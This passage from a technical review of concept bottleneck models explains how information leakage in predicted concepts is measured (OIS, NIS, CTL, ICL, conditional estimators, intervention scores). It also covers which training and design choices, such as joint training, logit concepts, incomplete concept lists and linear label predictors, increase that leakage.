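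Rounding the predicted value for C₁ always gives the right answer, but the value is impure because it has 1 bit of interconcept leakage about C₂. A label predictor could use this value alone and ignore the predicted value for C₂. Correcting C₂ would then have no effect on the predicted label, even though the true label depends on C₂. A conditional measure of zero therefore guarantees only that the predicted concepts add no information about the label beyond the full set of true concepts, not that each predicted value represents only the concept it is named for.

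Now suppose there is a single concept, true half the time, and an independent hidden bit that no concept covers. The label has four values, one for each combination of the two. If the predicted concept carries only the hidden bit, it gives 1 bit of information about the label, and so does the true concept. The per-concept difference is therefore 0, although all the information in the predicted concept is leaked. The conditional measure is 1 bit, because the predicted concept supplies the hidden bit, which the true concept leaves unknown.

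An identity that follows from the definition of mutual information explains both results:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y) = I(\hat{C}_i;Y \mid C_i) - I(C_i;Y \mid \hat{C}_i).$$

The right-hand side is the information about the label that the predicted value adds to the true one, minus what the true value would add to the predicted one. The per-concept difference is thus leaked information minus lost information, and in the example with the hidden bit the two cancel. The model in that example would get the concept right only half the time, but partial cancellation can also occur in more accurate models. If the predicted value gets the concept wrong at random in 10% of cases, it loses 0.47 bits about the label, which would offset a leak of equal size about the hidden bit. In the exclusive-or example, no information is lost, and the definitions disagree because the per-concept difference accounts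 only for C₁, while the conditional measure also accounts for C₂.

The conditional measure better shows whether the label depends on something outside the concept list, but the pairwise comparison is also needed to catch cases like the exclusive-or. This matters for CUB, where concept values depend only on the species. If no two species match on all 112 attributes, the true concepts determine the species, and the conditional measure is zero for every model, however much information its individual concept values leak. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on incomplete concept sets use only 22 of the attributes.

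## How is leakage measured, and which measures can be trusted?

Leakage is a difference between two amounts of information, and nobody can calculate either amount exactly for a model that works on real images. So researchers estimate the difference from a sample of predictions, or look for one of its effects. There is no standard measure, and the ones in use can give conflicting results for the same model.

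Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues showed this with an intervention score, which summarizes how a model's label accuracy changes when true concept values replace the predicted ones. A score of 0 means the accuracy changes as it should, and higher scores mean a worse response. They compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracies. The scores were 0 and 0.301 in one pair, and 0 and 0.674 in another.

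### Rounding the concepts

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap between soft and hard concepts, which is how much label accuracy falls when you round the predicted concept probabilities to 0 or 1. Measuring it requires only test images with known labels, not true concept values. In the four-cluster dataset of Lockhart and colleagues, the gap was 36 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the information removed by rounding does not improve the label predictor's accuracy.

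The effect of rounding concept predictions to 0 or 1 depends on whether you retrain the label predictor. Without retraining, it may do badly just because its training data didn't include such values. This would happen, for example, if the concept predictor's outputs all lay between 0.3 and 0.7. Fitting a new label predictor to the rounded values avoids this problem, but the comparison then shows how well a model could predict labels from the rounded concepts, rather than how the original model uses them.

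*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the test to images of fictional robots. The robots come in two types, which differ in body parts such as the head and feet. A program draws every robot, so the researchers know the exact rule that links the concepts to the label. They intervened on each model with its own answers, for example by replacing a predicted probability of 0.8 with "present". No concept switches between present and absent, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a wrong correction.

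They then compared this drop with the effect of intervening with true values. For a model whose concepts were single words ranked by CLIP, a network that matches images with text, interventions with true values lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on the robots they affected. Interventions with the model's own answers lowered it by the same amount. The drop apparently came from losing the model's continuous scores rather than from the content of the corrections.

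The gap in accuracy between unrounded and rounded concept scores can be zero in a model that leaks. When joint training on the bird photographs changed which concepts the model predicted as present, the rounded scores identified the species as well as the unrounded ones did. The gap can also be large in a model with no hidden code. A calibrated probability of 0.5 for a bird whose breast is hidden by reeds may reveal the species, and rounding removes that clue too. The gap is easy to compute and worth investigating when it is large, but it doesn't show where the extra information came from.

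### The Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) to test whether each predicted concept is pure. For every pair of concepts i and j, you train a probe, a small classifier that tries to work out the true value of concept j from the predicted value of concept i. The probe's AUC on fresh examples goes into a table with one row and one column per concept. You then fill a second table in the same way, with the true value of concept i in place of the predicted one. This second table is the oracle, and it records how much the concepts really have in common. With k concepts, the score is

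$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{C}, C) - \pi(C, C) \big\rVert_F,$$

where π stands for a table of AUCs and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so no entry should differ by more than 0.5, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. Zero means that every predicted value reveals every concept exactly as well as the true value does.

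In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number problem, each named node predicted its own concept perfectly and the other two with an AUC of about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the oracle. Six of the nine AUCs therefore differ from the oracle's by about 0.15, which gives an OIS of roughly 0.25.

The main argument for OIS is that it makes few assumptions. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses it to evaluate a new training method, notes that it does not require the concepts to be independent or their representations to have a particular size. It therefore works for correlated bird attributes and for models that represent a concept by a vector. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) provides some indirect support, since methods that captured the relationships between concepts more robustly also had a lower OIS on most datasets. But the paper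 uses this agreement as evidence for its own metrics, so it supports OIS only if there are other reasons to trust those metrics.

Parisini and colleagues object that the score is above zero even for hard models and varies between runs of the same model. The first objection is not decisive by itself, because a hard model can also be impure. For example, a model that recognises only the torus and uses it to predict both the torus and the icosphere would be impure even if it rounded its outputs.

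A stronger objection is that the score will make a model look impure even if its only fault is predicting its concepts badly. The formula squares the differences, which removes their signs, so a predicted value that reveals too little raises the score as much as one that reveals too much. The formula also includes the table's diagonal, which records how well each value predicts its own concept.

Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, measured the size of this effect in models that judge from a CT scan whether a lung nodule is malignant. The concepts are six features that radiologists rate, such as how spiky the nodule's edge is. Only 6 of the 36 entries in the table lie on the diagonal, but those entries supplied 54% to 60% of the squared score in the five models they analysed. Their final model's values predicted other concepts with an average AUC only 0.005 above the oracle's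 0.680, a difference within the margin of error, even though its OIS of 0.344 suggests considerable impurity. The model's main fault was that its values predicted their own concepts poorly, with an AUC of 0.694.

Parveen and Zia propose reporting that difference in averages, which they call EXCESS, separately from the diagonal. In one comparison, giving each concept its own group of channels inside the network lowered EXCESS by 0.024, with a reduction in all five subsets of the data, while OIS hardly changed (0.349 against 0.347). In another, OIS ranked a model with gates that shut out parts of the image as less pure than one without (0.349 against 0.335), though the gated model's EXCESS was lower by 0.036. They call this ranking wrong, but the gated model also predicted its own concepts less well, and when they adjusted for that, its advantage appeared in only three of the five subsets.

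Unlike OIS, EXCESS is a signed average, so a surplus in one pair of concepts can cancel a shortfall in another. In the final model, the average is close to zero, but the off-diagonal share of OIS implies a typical difference of about 0.12 per pair. Some of that must be noise, since each subset held only 133 to 162 nodules, but a strong leak between two concepts could also disappear in the average. Checking the table entry by entry is safer than relying on either summary.

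The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) looks for information spread over several values. For each concept, you rank the predicted values by how strongly they relate to it, for instance by correlation. Those above a threshold β form the concept's niche. You then train a classifier to predict the concept from all the values outside the niche, and average its AUC over the concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1:

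$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{NI}_i(\beta)\, d\beta,$$

where NIᵢ(β) is the AUC for concept i. Here the value for "no impurity" is 0.5, not 0, because it means that values that seem unrelated to a concept predict it no better than chance. A score near 1 means that information about the concepts is scattered across the bottleneck.

Unlike OIS, NIS does not subtract an oracle baseline, so even a perfect concept predictor can score above 0.5. For example, ten true attributes of a bird may each be only weakly related to its breast colour but together identify its species, and therefore its breast colour. Poor concept predictions also distort NIS. A predicted value that correlates only moderately with its own concept falls outside that concept's niche at high thresholds, so the classifier can use it to predict the concept.

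OIS and NIS also fail to detect when a model predicts a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes models trained on pictures of two objects. In some models, changing the image outside a concept's region altered the prediction for that concept much more than in others, but both scores indicated no impurity in any of the models. The scores compare predicted values with true ones on unaltered images, so they do not measure which pixels a prediction depends on.

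### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues proposed a pair of scores based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the per-concept difference from the previous section, divided by the entropy of the label and cut off at zero:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right).$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do. To put both amounts on one scale, it divides each by the square root of the product of the two entropies:

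$$R(A;B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat{C}_i;\hat{C}_j) - R(C_i;C_j)\big).$$

Averaging over all concepts, or over all pairs of concepts, gives one figure per model. Both scores require true concept values, and CTL also requires labels. A score of zero means that no predicted value carries more information about the label, or about another predicted value, than the true values would.

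ICL compares two predicted values, while OIS compares a predicted value with a true one. In the cat and dog code, the values for "fur" and "tail" each determine the other, because both depend on the species. ICL therefore reaches its maximum of 1, if the term for the true values, which never vary, counts as 0. Neither predicted value provides extra information about whether an animal really has fur or a tail, so this is not impurity in the earlier sense. ICL measures any information that two predicted concepts share, including information about something not on the concept list.

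Estimating mutual information for continuous values is difficult, since no two examples have exactly the same value and there are no frequencies to count. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method known as KSG. Take each example and find its third-nearest neighbour, measuring distance on both values at once. Then count how many examples lie within that distance on the first value alone, n₁, and on the second value alone, n₂. The estimate for N examples is

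$$\hat{I} = \psi(3) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_1 + 1) + \psi(n_2 + 1) \big\rangle,$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm, and the angle brackets mean an average over the examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples. If the two values are independent, about 55 examples will be close on either value alone, and the terms almost cancel: ln 3 + ln 1,000 − 2 ln 55 ≈ 0. If the values are copies of each other, an example that is close on one is also close on the other, so the counts stay near 3 and the estimate is about 5.8 nats. For a label, which has no distances, a variant of the method looks for neighbours among the examples with the same label.

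With 10,000 examples, the estimate for two copies would be about 8.1 nats instead of 5.8. A continuous value has no fixed entropy in the ordinary sense, because it can always have more decimals. The entropies of the predicted concepts in the ICL formula therefore depend on how one estimates them, and comparisons of ICL between datasets of different sizes need caution. CTL is less affected because it divides by the well-defined entropy of the label.

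Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, used both scores to check whether their method increases leakage. They train ten models together and reward them for predicting different concept values at nearly the same accuracy, so that a user can choose among them. This reward could have led the models to encode extra information in their concepts. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, however, leakage was no higher by either score. The average CTL was 0.157, against 0.184 for models trained without the reward, and the average ICL was 0.038, against 0.044.

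The less leaky set of models had a CTL of 0.157. The entropy of a label with 50 possible values is at most 5.6 bits, so taken at face value, this score corresponds to as much as 0.9 bits of surplus information about the animal per predicted concept. That upper limit is close to the 1 bit that the true value of a yes-or-no concept can carry at most.

### Testing the scores against interventions

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores by calculating how closely each tracked the intervention score across many models. They used CUB and HAM10K, a collection of about 10,000 images of pigmented skin lesions.

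| Score | Correlation with intervention score on CUB | Correlation on HAM10K |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| ICL | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| OIS | 0.44 | −0.06 |

CTL correlated best with how models responded to corrections on both datasets, while OIS had almost no correlation with it on the HAM10K skin images. If these are linear correlations, CTL accounts for about half of the variation in the intervention score on CUB and a quarter on HAM10K. A model's CTL is therefore a useful warning about its behaviour under interventions, but it does not replace testing interventions directly. It would also help if other researchers repeated the comparison, since those who ran it devised two of the three scores.

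Even a perfect measure of leakage would not correlate perfectly with the success of corrections, since corrections can fail for other reasons. In one subset of their lung data, Parveen and Zia found that replacing all six predicted concepts with the radiologists' ratings lowered the AUC for malignancy in all three runs, in one of them from 0.876 to 0.856. Leakage or an unusual set of ratings could explain the drop, and they could not tell which was responsible. An intervention score of 0 also does not prove that a model is free of leakage, because leaked information might remain in a component that corrections do not change.

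### What CTL and ICL miss

CTL examines one concept at a time, and ICL examines two concepts without the label, so both can miss a code that depends on a combination of values. Suppose half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures have a light background. The concept predictor gives "fur" a probability of 0.95 if the background is light and 0.93 if it is dark. For cats, it gives "tail" the same probability as "fur". For dogs, it gives "tail" 0.93 when "fur" is 0.95, and 0.95 when "fur" is 0.93.

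| Picture | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, light background | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cat, dark background | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dog, light background | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Dog, dark background | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Each value on its own is unrelated to the species, so CTL is 0. The two values are also unrelated to each other, so ICL is 0. Yet comparing them identifies every animal, because they match for cats and differ for dogs.

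CTL can also give hard concepts a good score simply because a yes-or-no value can carry at most 1 bit. Suppose a concept is true of every bird in half the species and of no bird in the other half, with equally many birds in each half. Its true value then already carries 1 bit about the species. If training turned the hard concept into a code for a different split of the species into halves, the predicted value would still carry no more than 1 bit, and CTL would still be 0.

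Finally, both scores measure information in the predicted concepts whether or not the model uses it. The robot benchmark contains two examples. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for one training run each of four kinds of model. The models' concept list named only six of the ten robot foot types, so 40% of the test robots had feet the list could not describe. The last column of the table gives the result of the earlier test, which replaced each model's concepts with its own rounded answers.

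| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM, which represents concepts as random vectors | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM, which also predicts labels directly from the image | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The ECBM shows almost no leakage on CTL and ICL because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A user who read the concept values as the reasons for the label would therefore be misled more thoroughly than by a model with moderate leakage. The rounding test does detect a problem, because an intervention makes the ECBM switch to its concepts and its accuracy drops.

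The standard model shows the reverse pattern: its CTL is clearly above zero, but it does not lose accuracy when its own concept predictions are rounded. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, so training did not teach it to exploit small differences between probabilities. For the CEM and ProbCBM, both kinds of measure point to leakage, though part of their accuracy loss could come from the change in the form of the label predictor's inputs. An intervention replaces the CEM's mixture of "present" and "absent" vectors with one of the two, and replaces a vector that ProbCBM computes from the image with a fixed one.

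### Estimating the conditional measure with classifiers

The conditional measure I(Y;Ĉ|C) considers all the concepts together, so it would detect the code in the pictures with light and dark backgrounds. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it with two classifiers. One learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and the other learns to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. If L is a classifier's average loss on fresh examples, then

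$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C) \approx L(C) - L(\hat{C}, C).$$

For the cats and dogs, the first loss is 0.69 nats (1 bit) and the second can come close to 0, so the estimate is about 1 bit. An estimate of zero means that the predicted concepts don't help a classifier that is already given the true ones.

The method works only if the classifiers' probabilities are realistic, because overconfidence raises the loss. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a loss of 0.33 nats. If it reports 99% instead, its loss is 0.47 nats, although it makes the same errors. Makonnen and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's logits by one constant to match its confidence to its accuracy without changing the predicted labels.

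The amount of leakage in the synthetic data is adjustable. Some input features determine the true concepts, and the rest form the leak term. When more features determine the concepts, fewer remain to leak, so the leakage estimate should fall. The experiments covered 30 levels of leakage with 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts, and two levels of noise, averaging five runs for each combination.

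The estimate fell as expected in nearly all combinations, but its reliability depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, gave the clearest trend. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests, which average many independently grown trees, often gave estimates that barely changed with the amount of leakage.

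Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues found negative estimates only in their smallest setting, most often with random forests, and attribute them to noise and the limits of the implementation. They can occur because the method fits the two classifiers separately. The classifier with more inputs should never do worse, since the extra inputs can be ignored, but with few examples it can fit noise in them and do worse.

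A positive estimate can also be wrong, and this is harder to notice. If the classifier that receives only the true concepts is too weak to learn the real rule, its loss will be too high, and the difference will look like leakage. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts and the first classifier can only add up weighted inputs, so it does no better than chance. If one predicted value happens to encode the exclusive-or in a form the second classifier can use, that classifier will succeed, and the estimate will be 1 bit when the true conditional measure is 0.

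The validation shows that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that its value in bits is accurate. Makonnen and colleagues used only synthetic data. Their most realistic test was a small trial with jointly trained soft models, in which the estimate fell as the concept weight rose, as expected from theory. CUB's species-level concepts may leave nothing for the measure to detect, so it would be of little use there.

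They suggest dividing the estimate by I(Y;X|C), the information about the label that the input holds beyond the true concepts. The ratio would run from 0 to 1 and give the share of that information that had leaked, making models with different concept lists easier to compare. It would require a third classifier that predicts the label from the input and the true concepts. For a complete concept list, the ratio would be undefined, since it would be zero divided by zero.

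### Contributions from irrelevant concepts

The scores based on information do not measure which concepts a decision depends on. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) use a score called Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC) to measure how much a model's decision for a class depends on concepts that are irrelevant to that class. A score of zero would mean that irrelevant concepts contribute nothing. If they do contribute, their values probably carry other information. In the parity experiment with no 4s or 5s, for instance, the whole decision came from two concepts that applied to none of the images.

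Their remedy is to let the model use only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. They compared architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and found that models with this restriction can still reach state-of-the-art accuracy on commonly used image datasets. A user can then check the reasons for an answer more easily, because every concept that counts towards it belongs to the class.

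This restriction does not prevent a relevant concept from leaking. Fur is relevant to both cats and dogs, so the cat and dog code could pass the test unchanged. The restriction may also rule out sound reasoning. Some of the equally accurate models that Feng and colleagues found recognised a beaver largely by the absence of features such as stripes. Stripes could be considered irrelevant to beavers or useful for excluding tigers, so the score depends on how relevance is defined.

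### Choosing a measure

For a model that people will correct, the intervention score is the most direct test, and CTL is the best-supported early warning. The conditional measure comes closest to the meaning of leakage, but its estimator still needs validation on real images. The individual entries in the OIS table are informative, but their single total does not distinguish impurity from inaccurate concepts. Before using any score computed from concept values alone, it is worth checking that the label depends on those values, because CTL and ICL did not reveal whether it did for the ECBM.

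| Question | Measure | What a good result can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label predictor rely on details that rounding removes? | Soft–hard accuracy gap | Leakage in the rounded values |
| Does a predicted concept reveal other true concepts? | OIS table without its diagonal | Use of the wrong part of the image |
| Does a single concept carry extra information about the label? | CTL | Codes that combine several concepts |
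| Do two predicted concepts share extra information? | ICL | Codes that combine three or more concepts |
| Do all the predicted concepts together add information about the label? | Classifier estimate of I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | Impurity when the true concepts settle the label |
| Does a decision draw on concepts unrelated to the class? | ICC | Leakage through relevant concepts |
| Do corrections improve the answer? | Intervention score | Leakage that corrections leave in place |

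## Which training and design choices increase leakage?

Joint training tends to leak the most, because the label loss changes the learned concepts. Independent training leaks the least in practice, because the label predictor is trained on the annotated concepts and so can't learn to use extra information in the predicted ones. Within joint training, leakage increases with a low weight on the concept loss, concept values that can carry more information than the annotations, an incomplete concept list, and a label predictor that is too simple for the task.

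### Independent, sequential and joint training

In independent training, the label predictor learns only from true concept values, which don't contain the small differences that carry leaked information. In the cats and dogs example, "fur" and "tail" are always 1, so nothing in training pushes the predictor to put a large weight on the difference between them. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore uses independently trained models with soft concepts as a baseline with minimal leakage.

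The drawback of independent training is that the label predictor learns from 0s and 1s but then receives values such as 0.3 and 0.7. In the X-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues, the independent model did slightly worse than the others when using its own concept predictions, but it had the lowest error once true values replaced the predictions for all ten concepts. Independent training also can't make up for missing concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the concept list for CUB, independent models lost more accuracy than models that leak more.

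Sequential and independent training use the same concept predictor. The predicted concepts therefore carry the same information in both regimes, and a score computed from concept values alone, such as CTL, is the same for both. But only the sequential label predictor is trained on those predictions, so it can exploit any pattern in them, which is how the parity model reached 69% without any useful concepts.

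Adding concepts can also increase leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained sequential models to tell odd digits from even ones using meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through pixel space. With one such concept, using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no values raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. With 100 concepts, the gap was 14.1 points, and the probabilities gave 92.4% accuracy, not far below the 99% that a network achieved from the pixels. Adding relevant concepts leaves less task information missing from the concept set, but each added probability can also carry extra information about the input to the label predictor.

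Joint training can encode label information in the concepts even when this makes the concept predictions less accurate. On the bird photographs, for example, it cut concept accuracy by about 20 points.

### The early case against joint training

Margeloiu and colleagues tested the three regimes in 2021 by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. One clinical finding gives limited information about a knee, so a model limited to that finding should grade the X-ray poorly. They trained a separate model for each of the ten findings and compared it with a label predictor given the finding's true value. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade, where grades range from 0 to 3.

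| Source of the concept values | One concept, range | One concept, average | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with any one concept as with all ten, and Margeloiu and colleagues described it as having no bottleneck. They judged that the sequential and independent models performed similarly to the true concept values. However, the sequential model did better than the true value for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, which is consistent with the later discovery that sequential training also leaks.

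The test exaggerates how much leakage joint training causes in ordinary use. A list with one finding leaves out most of what determines the grade, so leaking improves the model's grade predictions far more than it would with all ten. A single concept loss probably also has less weight relative to the label loss than ten do.

They also checked whether the label predictors for the birds gave each concept its proper importance. They used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each input contributes to an output, to compare the trained models with a label predictor that received true concepts. An R² of 1 would mean identical patterns of importance, but sequential training reached only 0.47 and joint training 0.24.

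Their best-known result comes from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird instead of the wing. For "leg colour", three methods all failed to highlight the leg. This happened in both joint and independent models, so joint training can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that CUB's concept values depend only on the species, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour.

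Later work supports this interpretation but doesn't settle it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found misplaced saliency maps in all three training regimes, and models that predicted the length of a bird's bill without needing to see the bill. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that these models should be tested on data with concepts labelled image by image before anyone concludes that they can't find the right part of an image. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

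"Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?" concludes that independent training might be the only regime that meets the design's goals. The one-concept test supports this conclusion, as does Koh and colleagues' finding that independent models respond best to corrections. The saliency maps don't support it, because independent models failed that test too.

### A low concept weight

Koh and colleagues jointly trained an X-ray model with a concept weight of 0.01 instead of 1, which put too little emphasis on the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error in predicting the grade, whereas the same corrections greatly reduced the error of the other models.

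The effect of a weight of 0.01 depends on how many concepts it applies to. Koh and colleagues used the same weight for their main bird model, where it adds up to 1.12 across 112 concepts, compared with only 0.1 across the ten X-ray concepts. A weight that works for one dataset may therefore be far too low for another.

Parisini and colleagues measured the effect with CTL and ICL as part of a series of experiments on the causes of leakage. They used CUB, the HAM10K skin images and three synthetic problems, in which they could set the rule linking concepts to labels. One was a version of the three-number problem. The other two, dSprites and 3dshapes, consist of computer-drawn shapes with concepts such as size and position. The researchers trained each kind of model five times and counted one kind as leakier than another if both scores were clearly higher, or if one was clearly higher and the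 other about the same.

Leakage fell as the concept weight rose, as it had in the small trial by Makonnen and colleagues, but it levelled off above zero. This is expected because joint training approaches sequential training as the weight grows, and sequential training also leaks. A higher weight can remove the incentive to encode the label in the concepts, but the concept probabilities still leak some information about it.

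When the weight on the concept loss was above about 10, that loss dominated and the models often failed to learn the label. On the three-number problem, only three of five training runs reached 90% label accuracy at weights of 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in soft models rose again at high weights, to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend looking for a middle range, which differs between datasets and kinds of model.

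### Concept values that can express too much

A yes-or-no annotation has two possible values, while a probability or logit has a continuous range. In the same experiments, logit models leaked more than soft models, except at low concept weights, where the two leaked about equally. Raising the concept weight reduced leakage less in logit models, and their lowest achievable leakage was higher on every dataset.

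A logit holds no more information than the matching probability, so logits probably leak more because training can more easily use them to pass extra information to the label predictor. Suppose a concept is present and the model varies its logit between 4 and 8. The concept loss changes by less than 0.02 nats, because the model is confident and correct either way. The label predictor's input changes by 4 if it receives logits, but only from 0.982 to 0.9997 if it receives probabilities, so it needs a weight more than 200 times as large to get the same effect from probabilities.

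Concept embedding models leave even more room for leakage, because training compares only the concept's probability with the annotation, while the label predictor receives a whole vector. When Parisini and colleagues increased the concept weight, leakage in the probabilities fell, but each vector contained more information about the other concepts. Some of that increase may be harmless, since a vector that predicts its own concept better will also better predict concepts that usually occur with it. Their measure for vectors doesn't subtract this effect. Still, no setting they tried improved concept prediction while reducing the information the vectors contained about one another.

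### A concept list with gaps

Leakage can improve a jointly trained model's label accuracy more when concepts are missing. To measure the effect, Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from all five datasets. The table shows the label accuracy of a predictor given the true concept values, before and after the removal.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Accuracy with those kept |
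|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number problem | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

They then trained soft models jointly at low, medium and high concept weights. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the models with missing concepts leaked more than the models with the full list. At low weights, the two were about equally accurate, so leakage had supplied the missing information. At high weights, the models with missing concepts became less accurate because the concept loss kept them from encoding enough of that information.

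The gap can also determine whether leakage does visible damage. Espinosa Zarlenga found that several kinds of leaky model trained on 22 of the 112 bird concepts did not improve when corrected. The same kinds of model trained on all 112 did improve, though some only slightly.

### A label predictor that is too simple

A linear label predictor multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Designers often choose one because the weights show how much each concept counts. But if the true relationship between the concepts and the label isn't linear, joint training can reduce the label loss by distorting the predicted concept values until a linear rule fits them.

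Imagine a clinic that orders a follow-up when two tests disagree, meaning that exactly one is positive. No linear rule can reproduce this from the true results. Whatever the weights, the scores for "only the first" and "only the second" add up to the same total as the scores for "neither" and "both", so the first pair can't both lie above a threshold while the second pair both lie below it. If all four combinations are equally common, the best average label loss is 0.69 nats, the same as guessing. Joint training can get around this by changing the predicted values:

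| Positive tests | Predicted values | Sum | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| One | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

All the values still round to the correct result, and the rule "order a follow-up if the sum exceeds 1.25" is now always right. Its weights are easy to read but misleading, because they make every positive test look like a reason for a follow-up, when a second positive test is a reason against one. If a doctor confirms two positive tests by entering 1 for both, the sum becomes 2 and the model wrongly orders a follow-up.

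Distorting probabilities this far results in a concept loss of about 0.65 nats per patient, so training would do it only with a fairly low concept weight. With logits, the loss can be much smaller. Logits of 3 and 3 for two positive tests add up to 6, while 10 and −3 for one positive test add up to 7. A threshold of 6.5 separates them, yet every concept is correct with at least 95% confidence and the concept loss is only about 0.07 nats. Combining a linear label predictor with logit concepts is therefore particularly risky.

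Parisini and colleagues added products of concepts to the rules of their three synthetic problems. Soft models with a linear label predictor leaked more under the new rules in seven of nine comparisons, and a high concept weight generally didn't offset the increase.

One of the three problems, the modified three-number problem, is weaker evidence than it seems. A linear predictor with true concepts reportedly reached only 68.7% on it, but the stated rule makes the label 1 exactly when C₁ + C₂ + 2C₃ is at least 3, which a linear predictor can represent perfectly. Either training failed to find this solution or the experiment used a different rule. The test couldn't be run on CUB or HAM10K, where a linear predictor is almost perfect with true concepts, so the evidence comes only from synthetic data.

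The result may help explain an earlier finding by Koh and colleagues. Corrections helped their X-ray models less when the label predictor was linear, even though accuracy before the corrections was similar, and they couldn't explain why. In joint models, distorted concepts could be part of the reason. Independent models showed the effect too, although their label predictors had learned from true concept values. In those models, the linear predictor may have been unable to make full use of correct concepts.

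### Checks for designing a model

Parisini and colleagues turn these results into a sequence of checks:

1. Train several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only the more flexible ones do well, a linear predictor is likely to cause leakage, and its readable weights may not be worth that.
2. If even the flexible predictors do badly, the concept list is probably incomplete. Add concepts if possible, because a higher concept weight usually won't solve the problem.
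3. Choose a form for the concepts that can express no more than the annotations need. Yes-or-no concepts call for hard or soft values, while logits may suit concepts that vary continuously.
4. If the concepts are soft, use a fairly high concept weight and tune it with CTL and ICL.

The order of the first two checks matters because a simple label predictor and an incomplete concept list both cause low accuracy from true concepts and high leakage scores. Someone who tried only a linear predictor could pay to annotate new concepts when the old ones were enough.

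The first two checks are too easy to pass on CUB, because a label predictor can identify each species from its combination of concept values, whether or not the concepts are visible in the photograph. The checks are more informative when annotators label each image separately.

Researchers disagree most about what to do when the concept list remains incomplete. Parisini and colleagues say designers should conclude that the data don't suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that this would rule out most real applications, where incomplete lists are normal.

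## Do binary concepts stop leakage?

Rounding a concept to 0 or 1 erases small differences between probabilities, such as a gap between 0.95 and 0.93 that distinguishes cats from dogs. If both parts of the model also learn only from true concept values, training can't encode the label in the concepts. Many researchers therefore treat such a model as free of leakage. Others object that the 0s and 1s can still carry a lot of information about the label that the concept names don't explain.

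### How a hard model makes a prediction

Havasi and colleagues made the main case for binary concepts in 2022. Their hard model uses independent training and, as with the birds in the reeds, averages its answers over the possible concept values. For a long list of concepts, it draws random 0s and 1s according to the predicted probabilities and averages the label predictor's answers to the draws:

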